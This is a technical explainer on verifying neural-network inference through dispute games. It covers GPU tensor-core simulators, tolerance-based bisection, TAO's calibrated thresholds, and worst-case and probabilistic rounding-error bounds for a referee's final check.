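For the H100, the simulator adds all 16 products to the total in one step and keeps one more binary digit. It reproduced all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices bit for bit, in tests covering three GPU generations and three number formats. *Hawkeye* covers only matrix multiplication and leaves building the simulator into a complete model to later work.

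*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) covers eleven Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the recent B200. Khattak and Mikaitis argue that targeted tests can find only the features researchers think to test. They therefore compare each simulator with the real chip on 10 million random inputs, study any mismatches, correct the simulator, and repeat until none remain. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends this work to three generations of AMD chips, from the MI100 to the MI300X.

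Even these tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis calculate that 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations. A simulator that has passed every test may still differ from the chip on some rare input, and if the referee uses that simulator, an honest provider would lose a dispute over that input. The tests strongly support the match between simulator and chip but don't prove it, whereas IEEE 754 defines the exact result of an addition.

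Cankaya's emulator comes closest to a complete model. It reproduces tensor cores as well as the GPU's approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, which differ from correctly rounded results by up to two units in the last digit. Cankaya recorded the hardware's outputs for these functions in advance, covering every possible 32-bit input for the exponential. The emulator also needs a catalogue of the kernels that cuBLAS chooses for each matrix shape on each GPU type. It matched every intermediate number in the feed-forward part of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (operators 13 to 19 in the example layer) on the A100, L40, L40S and H100.

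The emulator doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Most of today's leading models work this way. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. On the H100 generation, the emulator also can't always reproduce results for texts of fewer than about 250 tokens, because cuBLAS sometimes uses proprietary kernels for them whose order of addition Cankaya has not worked out.

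Emulation takes far less computation for a referee than for a challenger without the right GPU. The referee has to emulate only the disputed operator, or a single tensor-core addition. Emulating a single tensor-core addition takes a handful of shifts and integer additions, so even a smart contract could do it. The challenger has to emulate the whole forward pass to build its trace. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day would take about three server processors for the raw arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of emulation. At that rate, one processor would take about a quarter of an hour per sequence, which is slow but practical for an occasional audit.

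### An earlier method: rounding logs

Before these simulators existed, Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the provider send its rounding decisions with its result. Both parties computed each operation in 64 bits and rounded the result to 32. Their 64-bit results still differed slightly, so the provider recorded which way it had rounded whenever a result lay near a rounding boundary. The other party then rounded the same way.

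With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU trained identical copies of an image network and of GPT-2, an early language model. Arun and colleagues cite a slowdown of 1.2 to 1.4 times for GPT-2, which is less than RepOps caused in their own training tests. But they also cite 18 MB of rounding records for every training step.

Their more basic objection is that the method assumes differences between machines always stay within the extra digits, which nothing guarantees. A sum with large terms that nearly cancel could break the assumption, and the honest parties would then disagree despite the log. They also claimed that RepOps works in lower precision, but at the time it supported only 32 bits. Srivastava and Boneh later co-authored *Hawkeye*, which needs no log and lets the provider keep its original kernels.

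### Which hardware gets the full guarantee?

The localisation guarantee returns in full if the provider, the challenger and the referee can all compute the same bits for every step.

| Method | Where results match | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Any processor | Scales and rounding rules | Some accuracy |
| Software floating point | Any processor | Order of every sum | Very slow for whole models |
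| RepOps | Supported CPUs and GPUs | Version of the software | 58% to 218% more inference time in the 2025 tests |
| Batch-invariant kernels | One GPU type | Software, kernel settings and usually the number of GPUs | From a few percent to several times the latency |
| Recorded set-up | One GPU type | Software and number of GPUs, with batch sizes recorded during the run | Challengers need the same GPU |
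| Simulation of the provider's GPU | Any processor, for GPU types with a simulator | Same as for a recorded set-up | Slow for challengers |

Fixed point and RepOps are the practical choices for parties with different hardware. Fixed point suits a smart contract best, because the contract can check a step with ordinary integer instructions. RepOps suits a client who referees on a normal computer and wants to keep the model's floating-point arithmetic. Its guarantee holds only on hardware where every operator matches. According to Gensyn's release notes, more operators now match the CPU on Apple chips, which suggests that some still don't.

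Batch-invariant kernels make results bit-exact among parties with the same type of GPU, but the referee needs that GPU too, or a simulator of it. The kernels remove the need to record batch sizes, and a simulator lets a referee without a GPU settle the last step. For a large provider with uniform hardware, combining the two is probably the cheapest way to resolve disputes exactly while running at close to normal speed.

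No method lets an A100 and an H100 each run its own fastest floating-point kernels and still produce the same hashes. Parties who want to use those kernels need a dispute game that accepts small numerical differences.

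## Can the search run on tolerances instead of exact matches?

The search can run on tolerances if they grow along the computation at least as fast as the rounding differences between honest runs can. A short proof shows that the search then still ends at a faulty step. In a deep network, however, these tolerances may become too wide to rule out many wrong results. *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents TAO, which uses much tighter tolerances measured on real GPUs. TAO's disputes take little computation, but the paper does not prove that the search finds the fault.

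### A tolerance for every state

A single tolerance of 0.01 failed in the eight-step game because each doubling widened the gap between two honest runs until it passed the limit. The remedy is to give each state *k* its own tolerance *Dₖ*. Choosing it takes two numbers per step:

- *eₖ* is the largest error an honest machine can make in step *k*, compared with exact arithmetic on the same input.
- *Lₖ* is the most by which step *k*, in exact arithmetic, can magnify a difference between two inputs. For doubling, *L* is 2.

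The parties start from the same state, so *D*₀ = 0. For every later state, it is enough that

*Dₖ* ≥ *Lₖ Dₖ*₋₁ + 2*eₖ*.

The product *Lₖ Dₖ*₋₁ accounts for the difference between the parties' inputs to the step, and 2*eₖ* accounts for one new rounding error from each party.

The search runs as before, except that two states now match if they differ by no more than the tolerance. It ends at a step *k* where the parties' inputs match and their outputs don't. Write *p* for the provider's states, *c* for those of an honest challenger, and *fₖ* for step *k* in exact arithmetic. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

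|*pₖ* − *cₖ*| ≤ |*pₖ* − *fₖ*(*pₖ*₋₁)| + |*fₖ*(*pₖ*₋₁) − *fₖ*(*cₖ*₋₁)| + |*fₖ*(*cₖ*₋₁) − *cₖ*|.

The three distances on the right are the provider's own error in the step, the magnified difference between the inputs, and the challenger's own error. The inputs match, so the magnified difference is at most *Lₖ Dₖ*₋₁. The challenger is honest, so its error is at most *eₖ*. The outputs don't match, so the distance on the left exceeds *Dₖ*. The provider's own error therefore exceeds *Dₖ* − *Lₖ Dₖ*₋₁ − *eₖ*, which is at least *eₖ*. No honest machine makes an error that large, so the provider's step is faulty.

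In the eight-step game, every step doubles its input, and only step 2 rounds, with an error of at most 0.002. The condition gives a tolerance of 0.004 at state 2, and the tolerance doubles at each later step.

| State | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.128 | 0.256 |
| Honest provider's distance from the challenger | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
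| Cheating provider's distance from the challenger | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 1.016 | 2.032 | 4.064 |

The challenger has no reason to dispute the honest provider's output. Against the cheating provider, the search finds a match at state 4, a mismatch at state 6 and a match at state 5. It ends at step 6, where the provider left out the 1, so the early rounding difference no longer keeps the search from finding the later fault.

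### What the condition guarantees

Either the provider's final output lies within *Dₙ* of an honest challenger's, or the search ends at a step whose own error is larger than any honest machine would make. This guarantee is weaker than the exact one because a provider can commit real faults and keep its payment if their combined effect on the final output stays within *Dₙ*.

An honest provider is safe against any challenger. Each of its steps errs by at most *eₖ*, so whichever step a dishonest challenger steers the search to will pass the test. This assumes that the referee can measure the error of a single step, starting from the provider's own input to that step, even though the referee's machine also rounds.

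The referee doesn't have to compare tensors during the search. The provider commits to its states by hash and sends their values to the challenger, who compares them privately and picks which half to search next. If the provider is honest, a lying challenger would only lead the search to a step that the provider computed correctly.

The same argument applies to a graph. Before and after each operator, the parties compare all tensors that later operators still need. For an operator that reads several of them, such as operator 12 in the example layer, *Lₖ Dₖ*₋₁ becomes a sum with one term for each input.

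What the guarantee is worth depends on the size of *Dₙ*. If *e* and *L* are the same at every step, the smallest tolerance that meets the condition is

*Dₙ* = 2*e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

The table shows this for *e* = 10⁻⁶, with 600 steps standing for the operators of the example model.

| Magnification *L* per step | *Dₙ* after 100 steps | *Dₙ* after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
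| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| 1.01 | 0.00034 | 0.078 |
| 1.1 | 0.28 | about 10²⁰ |

With *L* = 1, the tolerance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a dispute could expose almost any meaningful change to the output. With *L* = 1.1, it grows exponentially, and after 600 steps any output would be within the tolerance.

### How much does a transformer magnify differences?

Residual connections, such as operators 12 and 19 in the example layer, add a block's input back to its output. According to *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025), a block with a residual connection magnifies a difference by a factor of at most 1 + ρ, where ρ is the most that the function inside the block can magnify it. The example model's 32 layers contain 64 of these blocks, so even if ρ were 0.1 for each, the total magnification could reach 1.1⁶⁴, or about 450.

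*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) derives an error bound for normalisation that has the same form as the tolerance condition. The bound adds the new rounding error to the input error multiplied by a condition number, which measures magnification, but it also includes a remainder that grows with the square of the input error. Because of this remainder, *Lₖ* has to hold in a dispute for any two inputs up to *Dₖ*₋₁ apart, not only for inputs that are almost identical.

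*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) found that tiny changes to the inputs of two language models either vanished or grew sharply in the early layers. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of output change to input change had a median of 0 and a mean of nearly 9 million on one set of prompts, but the output never moved by more than 0.015 in those tests. When a tiny input change alters how one value is rounded, the output jumps by a small amount, and dividing that jump by the even smaller input change gives an enormous ratio. In the tolerance condition, such a jump counts towards *e*, the rounding error, and not towards *L*.

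Their figures for the exact derivative are more informative about *L*. For one short prompt, the largest magnification from the model's input to its final state was about 615. Spread evenly over 600 operators, that would be a factor of only 1.01 each. But the condition multiplies the worst cases of the individual operators, and that product can be far larger than the magnification of the whole chain, because the direction that one operator magnifies most is rarely the one that the next magnifies most.

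In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) measured the error across the layers of five models in 16-bit arithmetic by comparing each with a 32-bit run on the same tokens. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the mean squared error grew exponentially with depth. They measured absolute errors, so some of this growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers, but the growth is still a reason not to assume that *L* stays at 1.

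Zhu and colleagues also distinguish between errors that a layer inherits from earlier layers and errors it inherits from earlier tokens through the cached keys and values. If the text is fixed, the cache doesn't increase the number of layers an error can pass through. An error that reaches layer 20 has passed through at most 19 earlier layers, whichever token it started from. A long answer therefore doesn't by itself require the tolerance to grow with every token.

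### Restarting from the provider's state

When the parties compare two complete runs, every early difference carries over into all later comparisons. The challenger can avoid this by checking one slice, or stretch of consecutive steps, at a time. It loads the state that the provider committed to at the start of the slice, runs the slice itself, and compares its result with the provider's state at the end. Both parties start the slice from exactly the same input, so only errors that arise inside it affect the comparison.

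Checking results against a tolerance comes from work on verifying training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) has the verifier re-run selected stretches of a training run from saved checkpoints and accept differences up to a slack parameter, starting with the stretches where the weights changed most. *SciCheck* (2026) picks the stretches at random after the provider has committed to them, so the provider can't know which ones to compute honestly. It divides the gap between the provider's and verifier's results by the distance the weights moved during the stretch. The verifier sets the tolerance by re-running stretches of its own honest training and adding a margin to the largest error it sees.

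Both methods spot-check individual slices. A bisection search has to combine checks on slices of different lengths, which can make it stall. Suppose every slice has a tolerance of 1.0 and errors add up. The provider's result for one slice is off by 1.2, so the challenger rejects it. The challenger then checks the two halves and finds that each is off by only 0.6. Both pass, so the challenger has no half to choose for the next step.

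If both halves pass, the search could pick the second by elimination, but it would then continue through slices that all pass and end at a step the referee accepts, so the challenger would lose. One of the halves may still contain a faulty step that goes undetected because the tolerance is too wide for a short slice. Or no step may be faulty, and many acceptable errors may happen to point in the same direction.

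To prevent a stall, the tolerance of a slice must be large enough compared with those of its parts. Let slice *S* consist of part *A* followed by part *B*. Write *T* for the tolerance of a slice, *L*(*B*) for the most by which *B* magnifies a difference, and *e*(*B*) for the largest error an honest run of *B* can accumulate. The condition is

*T*(*S*) ≥ *L*(*B*) × *T*(*A*) + *T*(*B*) + 2*e*(*B*).

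The proof again uses the triangle inequality. Suppose both parts pass. The challenger started *B* from its own midpoint when it ran all of *S*, and from the provider's midpoint when it checked *B* alone. These midpoints differ by at most *T*(*A*), so the challenger's two results for *B* differ by at most *L*(*B*) × *T*(*A*) + 2*e*(*B*). The provider's end state is within *T*(*B*) of the challenger's result from checking *B* alone, and is therefore within *T*(*S*) of its result from running all of *S*. So if *S* fails, at least one part fails, and the search can always continue.

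In the stalled example, with *L* = 1 and negligible rounding, two halves with tolerances of 1.0 require a tolerance of 2.0 for the whole slice. The challenger would then have accepted the error of 1.2 at the start. If honest runs of each half stay within 0.5, the parties can instead lower the halves' tolerances to 0.5, and both halves correctly fail.

Restarting gives everyone exactly the same input to the last step, but it doesn't remove the dependence on *L*. The tolerance for the whole model still has to cover the tolerances of all its parts, each magnified by the parts that come after it.

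The challenger could avoid this by giving up the search and testing each operator separately on the provider's own inputs. That takes about one forward pass and can't stall, because no tolerance has to cover more than one operator. But the provider would have to send the output of every operator, about 6 billion numbers (24 GB) for the example model and prompt.

### How TAO sets its thresholds

Yao and colleagues first called their protocol NAO and published it as TAO at EuroSys 2026. They measure how much results differ between GPUs, because they consider it impractical to calculate how errors pass from one operator to the next in deep models. The key observation, according to a survey by Allen and colleagues, is that honest deviations aren't arbitrary, and that one can profile them for each operator and predict them statistically.

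Before anyone uses the model, its owner runs 50 inputs on four Nvidia GPUs (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). Four GPUs form six pairs, so each operator yields 300 comparisons between two output tensors. For each comparison, the owner computes the absolute and relative difference for every entry and records 23 percentiles of each, from the smallest difference to the largest. For every percentile, the owner keeps the highest value from the 300 comparisons and multiplies it by a safety factor of 3. The model's commitment includes the resulting thresholds, so nobody can change them during a dispute.

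The thresholds use percentiles because tensors change shape with the length of the input, which rules out a fixed threshold for each entry. Percentiles are also stricter than a single maximum. A provider that shifted every entry by the largest difference found between honest runs would pass a check on the maximum but fail one on the median, because most entries differ by much less between honest runs.

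Yao and colleagues tested whether 50 inputs are enough by tracking the median profile of each operator as they added inputs. For 90% of operators, the profile changed by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs. This supports the claim that typical differences are stable. But the thresholds depend on the highest values, and a rare input can raise a maximum without moving the median, so the safety factor has to cover such inputs.

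The thresholds also apply only to the hardware and software on which the owner measured them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU or library version may exceed the thresholds and cause disputes between honest parties. They suggest listing the permitted hardware and software and updating the thresholds when a new configuration arrives.

### How TAO searches

The provider runs the model and posts a hash that covers the weights, the graph, the input, the output and details such as the GPU type and kernel versions. A challenger who re-runs the model and finds a difference above the thresholds can open a dispute. Each round then has three steps:

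1. The provider cuts the disputed part of the graph into *N* slices of consecutive operators. For each slice it posts hashes of all the tensors that enter and leave it, with Merkle proofs that the operators and weights belong to the committed model.
2. The challenger runs the slices and compares the tensors that leave each one with the provider's. It computes the 23 percentiles of the absolute and relative differences and divides each by its threshold. A slice fails if any of these ratios is above 1.
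3. The challenger names the first slice that fails. It thereby accepts all earlier slices and the inputs of the slice it has named.

The rounds continue until one operator is left. Either a calculated error bound or a committee vote then decides the dispute. A party that doesn't act in time loses the round.

Yao and colleagues measured the cost of disputes with two slices per round for an image classifier, an image generator and two language models. PyTorch splits each of these models into 1,000 to 5,000 operators.

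| Model | Operations in a forward pass | Rounds | Challenger's work in the dispute, in forward passes | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 23 billion | 11 | 0.51 to 1.05 | 1.98 million |
| BERT-large | 19 billion | 11 | 0.50 to 1.06 | 1.98 million |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 802 billion | 12 | 0.39 to 1.24 | 2.07 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 485 billion | 13 | 0.46 to 1.00 | 2.16 million |

The challenger's work varies because some slices contain much heavier operators than others. This work is in addition to the full run in which the challenger noticed the discrepancy. The dispute's messages use about 2 million gas, close to the 1.8 million of Agatha's most expensive dispute.

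More slices per round shorten the search. For BERT-large, it fell from about 11 rounds with two slices to about 3 with twelve or more. The time for a dispute dropped steeply up to about six slices and then levelled off, because the first round, which has the largest slices, takes most of the time. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices. Their times exclude network delays, which matter more here than in a game over hashes because the challenger needs the provider's actual tensors. In the example model, the tensor passed from one layer to the next takes 16 MB.

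The settings that TAO requires made undisputed runs of Qwen3-8B only 0.3% slower. But the baseline for this comparison, like the one for RepOps, already uses 32-bit arithmetic, and TAO also requires IEEE 754 rounding and turns off the TF32 shortcut. Providers who normally serve models in 16 bits on tensor cores would lose far more than 0.3% of their speed by switching to these settings. To keep using 16-bit arithmetic, they would have to calibrate and justify thresholds for it.

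### Does TAO meet the conditions?

Yao and colleagues don't prove that a failing slice must contain a failing part, or that the last operator must be faulty. Whether TAO could meet either of the two conditions depends on what its thresholds measure and how the challenger runs a slice, and the paper can be read in two ways on each of these points.

It defines an operator's error as the difference between two executions on the same inputs, which would exclude error inherited from earlier operators. But the calibration procedure runs the model on each GPU and compares each operator's outputs, which would include inherited error unless the GPUs exchanged their intermediate results. The selection rule also doesn't specify whether the challenger "re-executes" a slice from its own tensors or the provider's. The statement that a failed comparison points to a fault within the slice or upstream of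 it suggests that the challenger uses its own tensors, but the rule that the challenger accepts the inputs of the slice it names suggests that it uses the provider's.

Suppose first that the thresholds include inherited errors and the challenger compares two complete runs. The search can't stall, because each tensor's threshold is the same in every round, but it may still end at the wrong operator. Yao and colleagues found that average errors between an H100 and an RTX 6000 stay nearly constant from the first operator to the last, apart from local spikes. If two neighbouring thresholds both equal *D*, the tolerance condition becomes (1 − *Lₖ*) × *D* ≥ 2*eₖ*. An operator that has any rounding error can satisfy this only if it shrinks differences (*Lₖ* < 1).

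For example, suppose the threshold is 3.0 units at two neighbouring operators. A cheating provider shifts the first operator's output by 2.9 units, and the second operator multiplies the shift by 1.1, to about 3.2. The search ends at the second operator, and the challenger loses because the provider carried out that operator correctly.

If the thresholds leave out inherited errors and the challenger restarts each slice from the provider's tensors, the thresholds suit a single operator but not a long slice. A long slice gathers rounding errors from all its operators, but the threshold at its end is no higher than for the last operator alone. The condition against stalls also cannot be met. A slice *S* and its second part *B* end at the same operator, so they have the same threshold, and the condition would require *L*(*B*) × *T*(*A*) + 2*e*(*B*) to be zero. A challenger whose search stalls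 has no failing slice to name, and under TAO's rules it loses if it doesn't act in time.

Most of the percentiles also don't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the first part of a slice shifts entries 1 and 2 of a five-entry tensor by 1, and the second part shifts entries 3 and 4 by 1. The median shift is 0 in each part but 1 in the whole slice, so with a threshold of 0.5 on the median, both parts would pass and the whole slice would fail. Of the 23 percentiles for absolute differences, only the maximum fits directly into the two proofs.

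None of this shows that TAO's search fails often. Both conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and they allow for the worst case at every step, whereas real rounding errors differ in sign and mostly cancel. An error from swapping in cheaper weights will usually be far above the thresholds and easy to locate, while the search is least reliable for errors close to them. Yao and colleagues argue that small permitted errors don't build up, citing adversarial tests and the flat error profile. The profile is good evidence if the measurements include inherited errors, but if every operator received the same inputs on both GPUs, it would be flat whether or not errors accumulate. The exponential growth that Zhu and colleagues observed doesn't settle the question either, because they used 16-bit arithmetic and TAO uses 32-bit.

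TAO would lose most of its precision if it set its tolerances by the proof instead. The proof requires an *e* that no honest machine ever exceeds. For most operators in Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues calculate worst-case errors between 0.001 and 0.01, but the differences they measured are mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. With *e* = 0.001, a chain of 100 steps would need a final tolerance of 0.2 even if no step magnified earlier errors.

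### Can every error be bounded?

Zheng and colleagues rejected tolerances for Agatha because some intermediate errors, such as the error in the reciprocal of a small number, have no bound. Near an input *x*, the reciprocal magnifies small differences by a factor of 1/*x*², which is 1 million at *x* = 0.001 and 1 trillion at *x* = 0.000001. No finite *L* therefore covers every input, and no finite tolerance satisfies the tolerance condition for all of them. Measuring relative differences would solve the problem for reciprocals, which leave small relative differences almost unchanged, but not for subtraction, which can magnify a relative difference without limit when the two numbers are nearly equal.

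The objection is too strong for a standard transformer, which doesn't divide by arbitrary numbers. Softmax implementations usually subtract the largest score before taking exponentials, so the sum they divide by includes a term equal to 1 and can't be smaller than that. Normalisation divides by the typical size of a row's entries, computed as a square root with a small constant, often 10⁻⁶, added inside it. With that constant, the divisor is at least 0.001, so the division magnifies differences at most 1,000 times. But multiplying such worst cases together across 32 layers, with two normalisations in each, gives a tolerance so large that no output could exceed it.

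TAO's design avoids that multiplication. Once the search reaches a single operator, the input is fixed, so only the operator's own rounding counts. For a 32-bit reciprocal of 0.001, the rounding error is at most 0.00006. This answers the objection for the final check.

During the search, TAO can rely only on its measurements. An operator that magnifies differences causes a spike in the calibration measurements and gets a higher threshold. This works if the 50 calibration inputs include cases as sensitive as those that occur later. If a customer's prompt brings some divisor closer to zero than any calibration input did, two honest runs can differ by more than the threshold, and an honest challenger may then open a dispute it will lose.

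## How can a referee judge one operator when several outputs are acceptable?

Once the search reaches a single operator, the referee must decide whether a correct kernel could have produced the provider's output from the provider's committed input. The referee can calculate how far rounding could have moved the result from its exact value and reject any output further away than that. Running the operator again would give only one of the acceptable results, and the referee can't list them all because even a sum of fifty numbers can be added in more orders than any computer could try.

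### Worst-case bounds

A correctly rounded operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −*u* and *u*. The unit roundoff *u* is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. In a sum of *n* products, each product goes through at most *n* roundings, one when the machine multiplies and up to *n* − 1 when it adds. As long as *nu* is less than 1, this gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ *nu*/(1 − *nu*) × (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*xₙ*|),

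where the *x*s are the exact products. For the 4,096 products behind each entry of the query projection, the factor in front is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The bound scales with the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be much larger than the result. If the absolute values add up to 100 but the products mostly cancel to 0.5, the bound allows an error of 0.024, or about 5% of the result.

The bound holds for every order of addition, so the referee doesn't need to know which kernel the provider used. Covering every order also makes the bound loose. An error as large as the bound would require almost every rounding to be off by the maximum amount in the same direction.

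BF16 has a unit roundoff of 2⁻⁸, so *nu* reaches 1 at 256 terms and the formula no longer gives a bound. The arithmetic also fails at 256 terms. A machine that adds 4,096 ones and keeps the running total in BF16 gets 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Mathematicians have removed the condition *nu* < 1 for some computations. But an allowed error as large as the sum of the absolute values would be useless to a referee, because a provider that always answered 0 would pass.

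GPUs usually avoid this problem by multiplying BF16 numbers but keeping the running total in 32 bits. The referee could then use a 32-bit bound for the sum and add one BF16 rounding at the end. Tensor cores cut off digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, so the bound would also need a larger constant there. TAO avoids both complications by requiring IEEE 754 arithmetic in 32 bits.

For operators other than sums, *TAO* splits the operator into basic steps. At each step, it multiplies the error from earlier steps by the step's derivative and adds the new rounding error. In a softmax where one score is 10 and the largest is 30, subtracting 30 from 10 can cause an error of up to 40*u* by TAO's formula. The exponential turns this into a relative error of up to 40*u* and adds up to 2*u* of its own. TAO has templates of this kind for 36 common operators.

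### The square-root bound

If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers with an average of zero, they partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of *n*. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned this old rule of thumb into a theorem. It replaces *nu*/(1 − *nu*) with approximately

λ × √*n* × *u*,

where a larger multiplier λ makes the bound wider but more reliable. TAO uses λ = 4. For 4,096 terms this gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 16 times tighter than the worst case.

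Yao and colleagues call TAO's theoretical bounds "sound", which should mean that no honest run can exceed them. The worst-case bound has this property wherever its model of rounding holds, but the square-root bound that they prefer in practice doesn't. The 99.93% reliability they give for it covers only the chain of roundings that a single product goes through on its way to the total. A sum of 4,096 products has 4,096 such chains, and all must stay within the bound.

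Higham and Mary handle this by adding up the chances of failure. For the product of an *m* × *n* matrix and an *n* × *p* matrix, the probability that the bound fails somewhere is at most

*mnp* × 2e^(−λ²/2).

With λ = 4, each chain adds 0.00067 to the bound on the failure probability, so the bound exceeds 1 with 1,491 or more terms. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even for one entry of the query projection. The table shows which multipliers would reduce the chance of any failure to one in a million.

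| What must stay within the bound | Multiplier λ | Bound for 4,096 terms |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of roundings | 5.4 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One output number | 6.8 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A million output numbers | 8.6 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All 4.1 million outputs of the query projection | 8.7 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Raising the multiplier from 4 to 8.6 roughly doubles the bound, which is still about seven times tighter than the worst-case bound. TAO could therefore fix this weakness with little downside.

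A different theorem reduces the multiplier a little. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) uses an inequality that can be applied to a whole sum as one random process, so the multiplier no longer depends on the number of chains. A million outputs would then need a multiplier of about 7.5. With λ = 4, the guarantee would still allow about 2,700 of the query projection's 4.1 million outputs to exceed the bound, and TAO's check fails if even one does.

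On ordinary data the multiplier of 4 is probably safe. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 inner products of random vectors with entries between 0 and 1, and a multiplier of λ = 1 was enough for all but one. In their tests on more than a thousand matrices from real applications, 2.26 was always enough, not counting 25 matrices they excluded because some numbers became too small for the format.

Errors in transformers should often be smaller still. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, prove much tighter bounds for random data with an average near zero, and the products in a transformer usually have mixed signs. GPUs also add in parallel, and according to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021), the error grows with the square root of the height of the tree of additions. A kernel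 that adds 4,096 numbers in pairs has a tree of height 12, which would make the bound about 18 times tighter. The referee could use this tighter bound only if it had the kernel's addition tree.

### When rounding errors are not independent

Ordinary rounding isn't random, since the same inputs always give the same error. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) therefore treats the square-root bound as a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding. The bound becomes a guarantee for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, by Connolly, Higham and Mary, proves that stochastic rounding meets the conditions of the theorem behind the bound.

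Higham and Mary found two cases where the bound fails for ordinary rounding. In the first, they added 100 million positive products in 32-bit arithmetic, and the error exceeded the bound after about a million terms because the total had become so large that many additions left it unchanged. In the second, the products were all identical, so each addition caused the same error until the total passed the next power of two, and the errors built up instead of cancelling.

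An adversary could look for such cases on purpose. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a sum of 512 ones, followed by a large number ω and then −ω. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic ω is 2²⁴, which is large enough that adding 1 to it doesn't change it. Adding from left to right gives 512, which is the exact sum. A kernel that starts with ω, then adds the ones one at a time and finally −ω, gets 0. Both results are legitimate.

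| Bound | Allowed error | Does 0 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | about 1,030 | Yes |
| Square root, λ = 4 | about 181 | No |
| Square root, λ = 8.6 | about 390 | No |

An honest provider whose kernel started with ω would fail the square-root check even with the larger multiplier, because all 512 errors have the same sign. A trained model is unlikely to contain such a sum by accident, but its owner could plant one. To guarantee that it never convicts an honest provider, a referee needs the worst-case bound, although that bound also lets larger deviations by a cheating provider pass.

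### Bounds for ideal arithmetic and deployed software

Szász and colleagues designed their example to test neural-network verifiers, programs that try to prove that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. Many verifiers calculate limits on the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, allowing for the verifier's own rounding. But the deployed network also rounds, and may add in a different order, so its output can fall outside those limits even when they are correct for exact arithmetic.

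A common method is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every partial total. If the verifier adds the 512 ones, ω and −ω from left to right, every total is exact and both limits end at 512, which excludes the result 0. Szász and colleagues prove that when the additions can happen in any order, there are always some inputs and orders for which the limits miss a possible result. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general.

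They hid several such sums in a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that an unexpected total makes the network give wrong answers. In one version, PyTorch on a GPU classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time, but 98.11% in batches of ten. All ten verifier set-ups detected this version but missed the version built on the 512 ones, although none of the eight software and hardware combinations tested triggered the missed version's wrong answers.

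TAO's worst-case formula avoids the problem with order because it covers every order of operations, but it still depends on the provider's software behaving as the formula assumes. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites tests in which some operators on Huawei's Ascend chips silently converted data to a less precise format. An honest provider with such software could exceed a bound that assumes 32-bit arithmetic without knowing why. Szász and colleagues conclude that a practical verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a known and fixed order of operations.

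TAO's calculations leave out products of two or more small errors and ignore the rounding that occurs when the bounds themselves are computed in 64 bits. Both effects are normally tiny.

A more serious gap is that TAO compares the provider's output with a 32-bit reference run instead of the exact result. An honest provider could fail if its output and the reference erred in opposite directions, as 6.999 and 7.002 did in the eight-step game. The referee could double the bound or compute the reference in 64 bits, which reduces the worst-case factor for 4,096 terms to about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

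### A proof or a vote

At the last operator, TAO's challenger computes its own reference and compares it with the provider's output. It then chooses one of two routes:

1. If any output number lies outside the theoretical bound, the challenger demands a proof. The provider must prove cryptographically that a standard 32-bit run gives a certain reference, that the bound follows from the committed inputs, and that every number in its output lies within that bound. A smart contract checks the proof, and the provider loses if it can't supply a valid one.
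2. If every number lies within the bound, the challenger can still call for a vote. Each member of a randomly chosen committee runs the operator and compares the result with the provider's, using the percentile thresholds from the calibration runs. The majority decides.

The proof suits large errors, such as those from a different model, while the vote can deal with small ones because the measured thresholds are much tighter than the theoretical bounds. The dispute overhead that Yao and colleagues report includes the challenger's work in reaching the last operator but not the provider's work in producing a proof.

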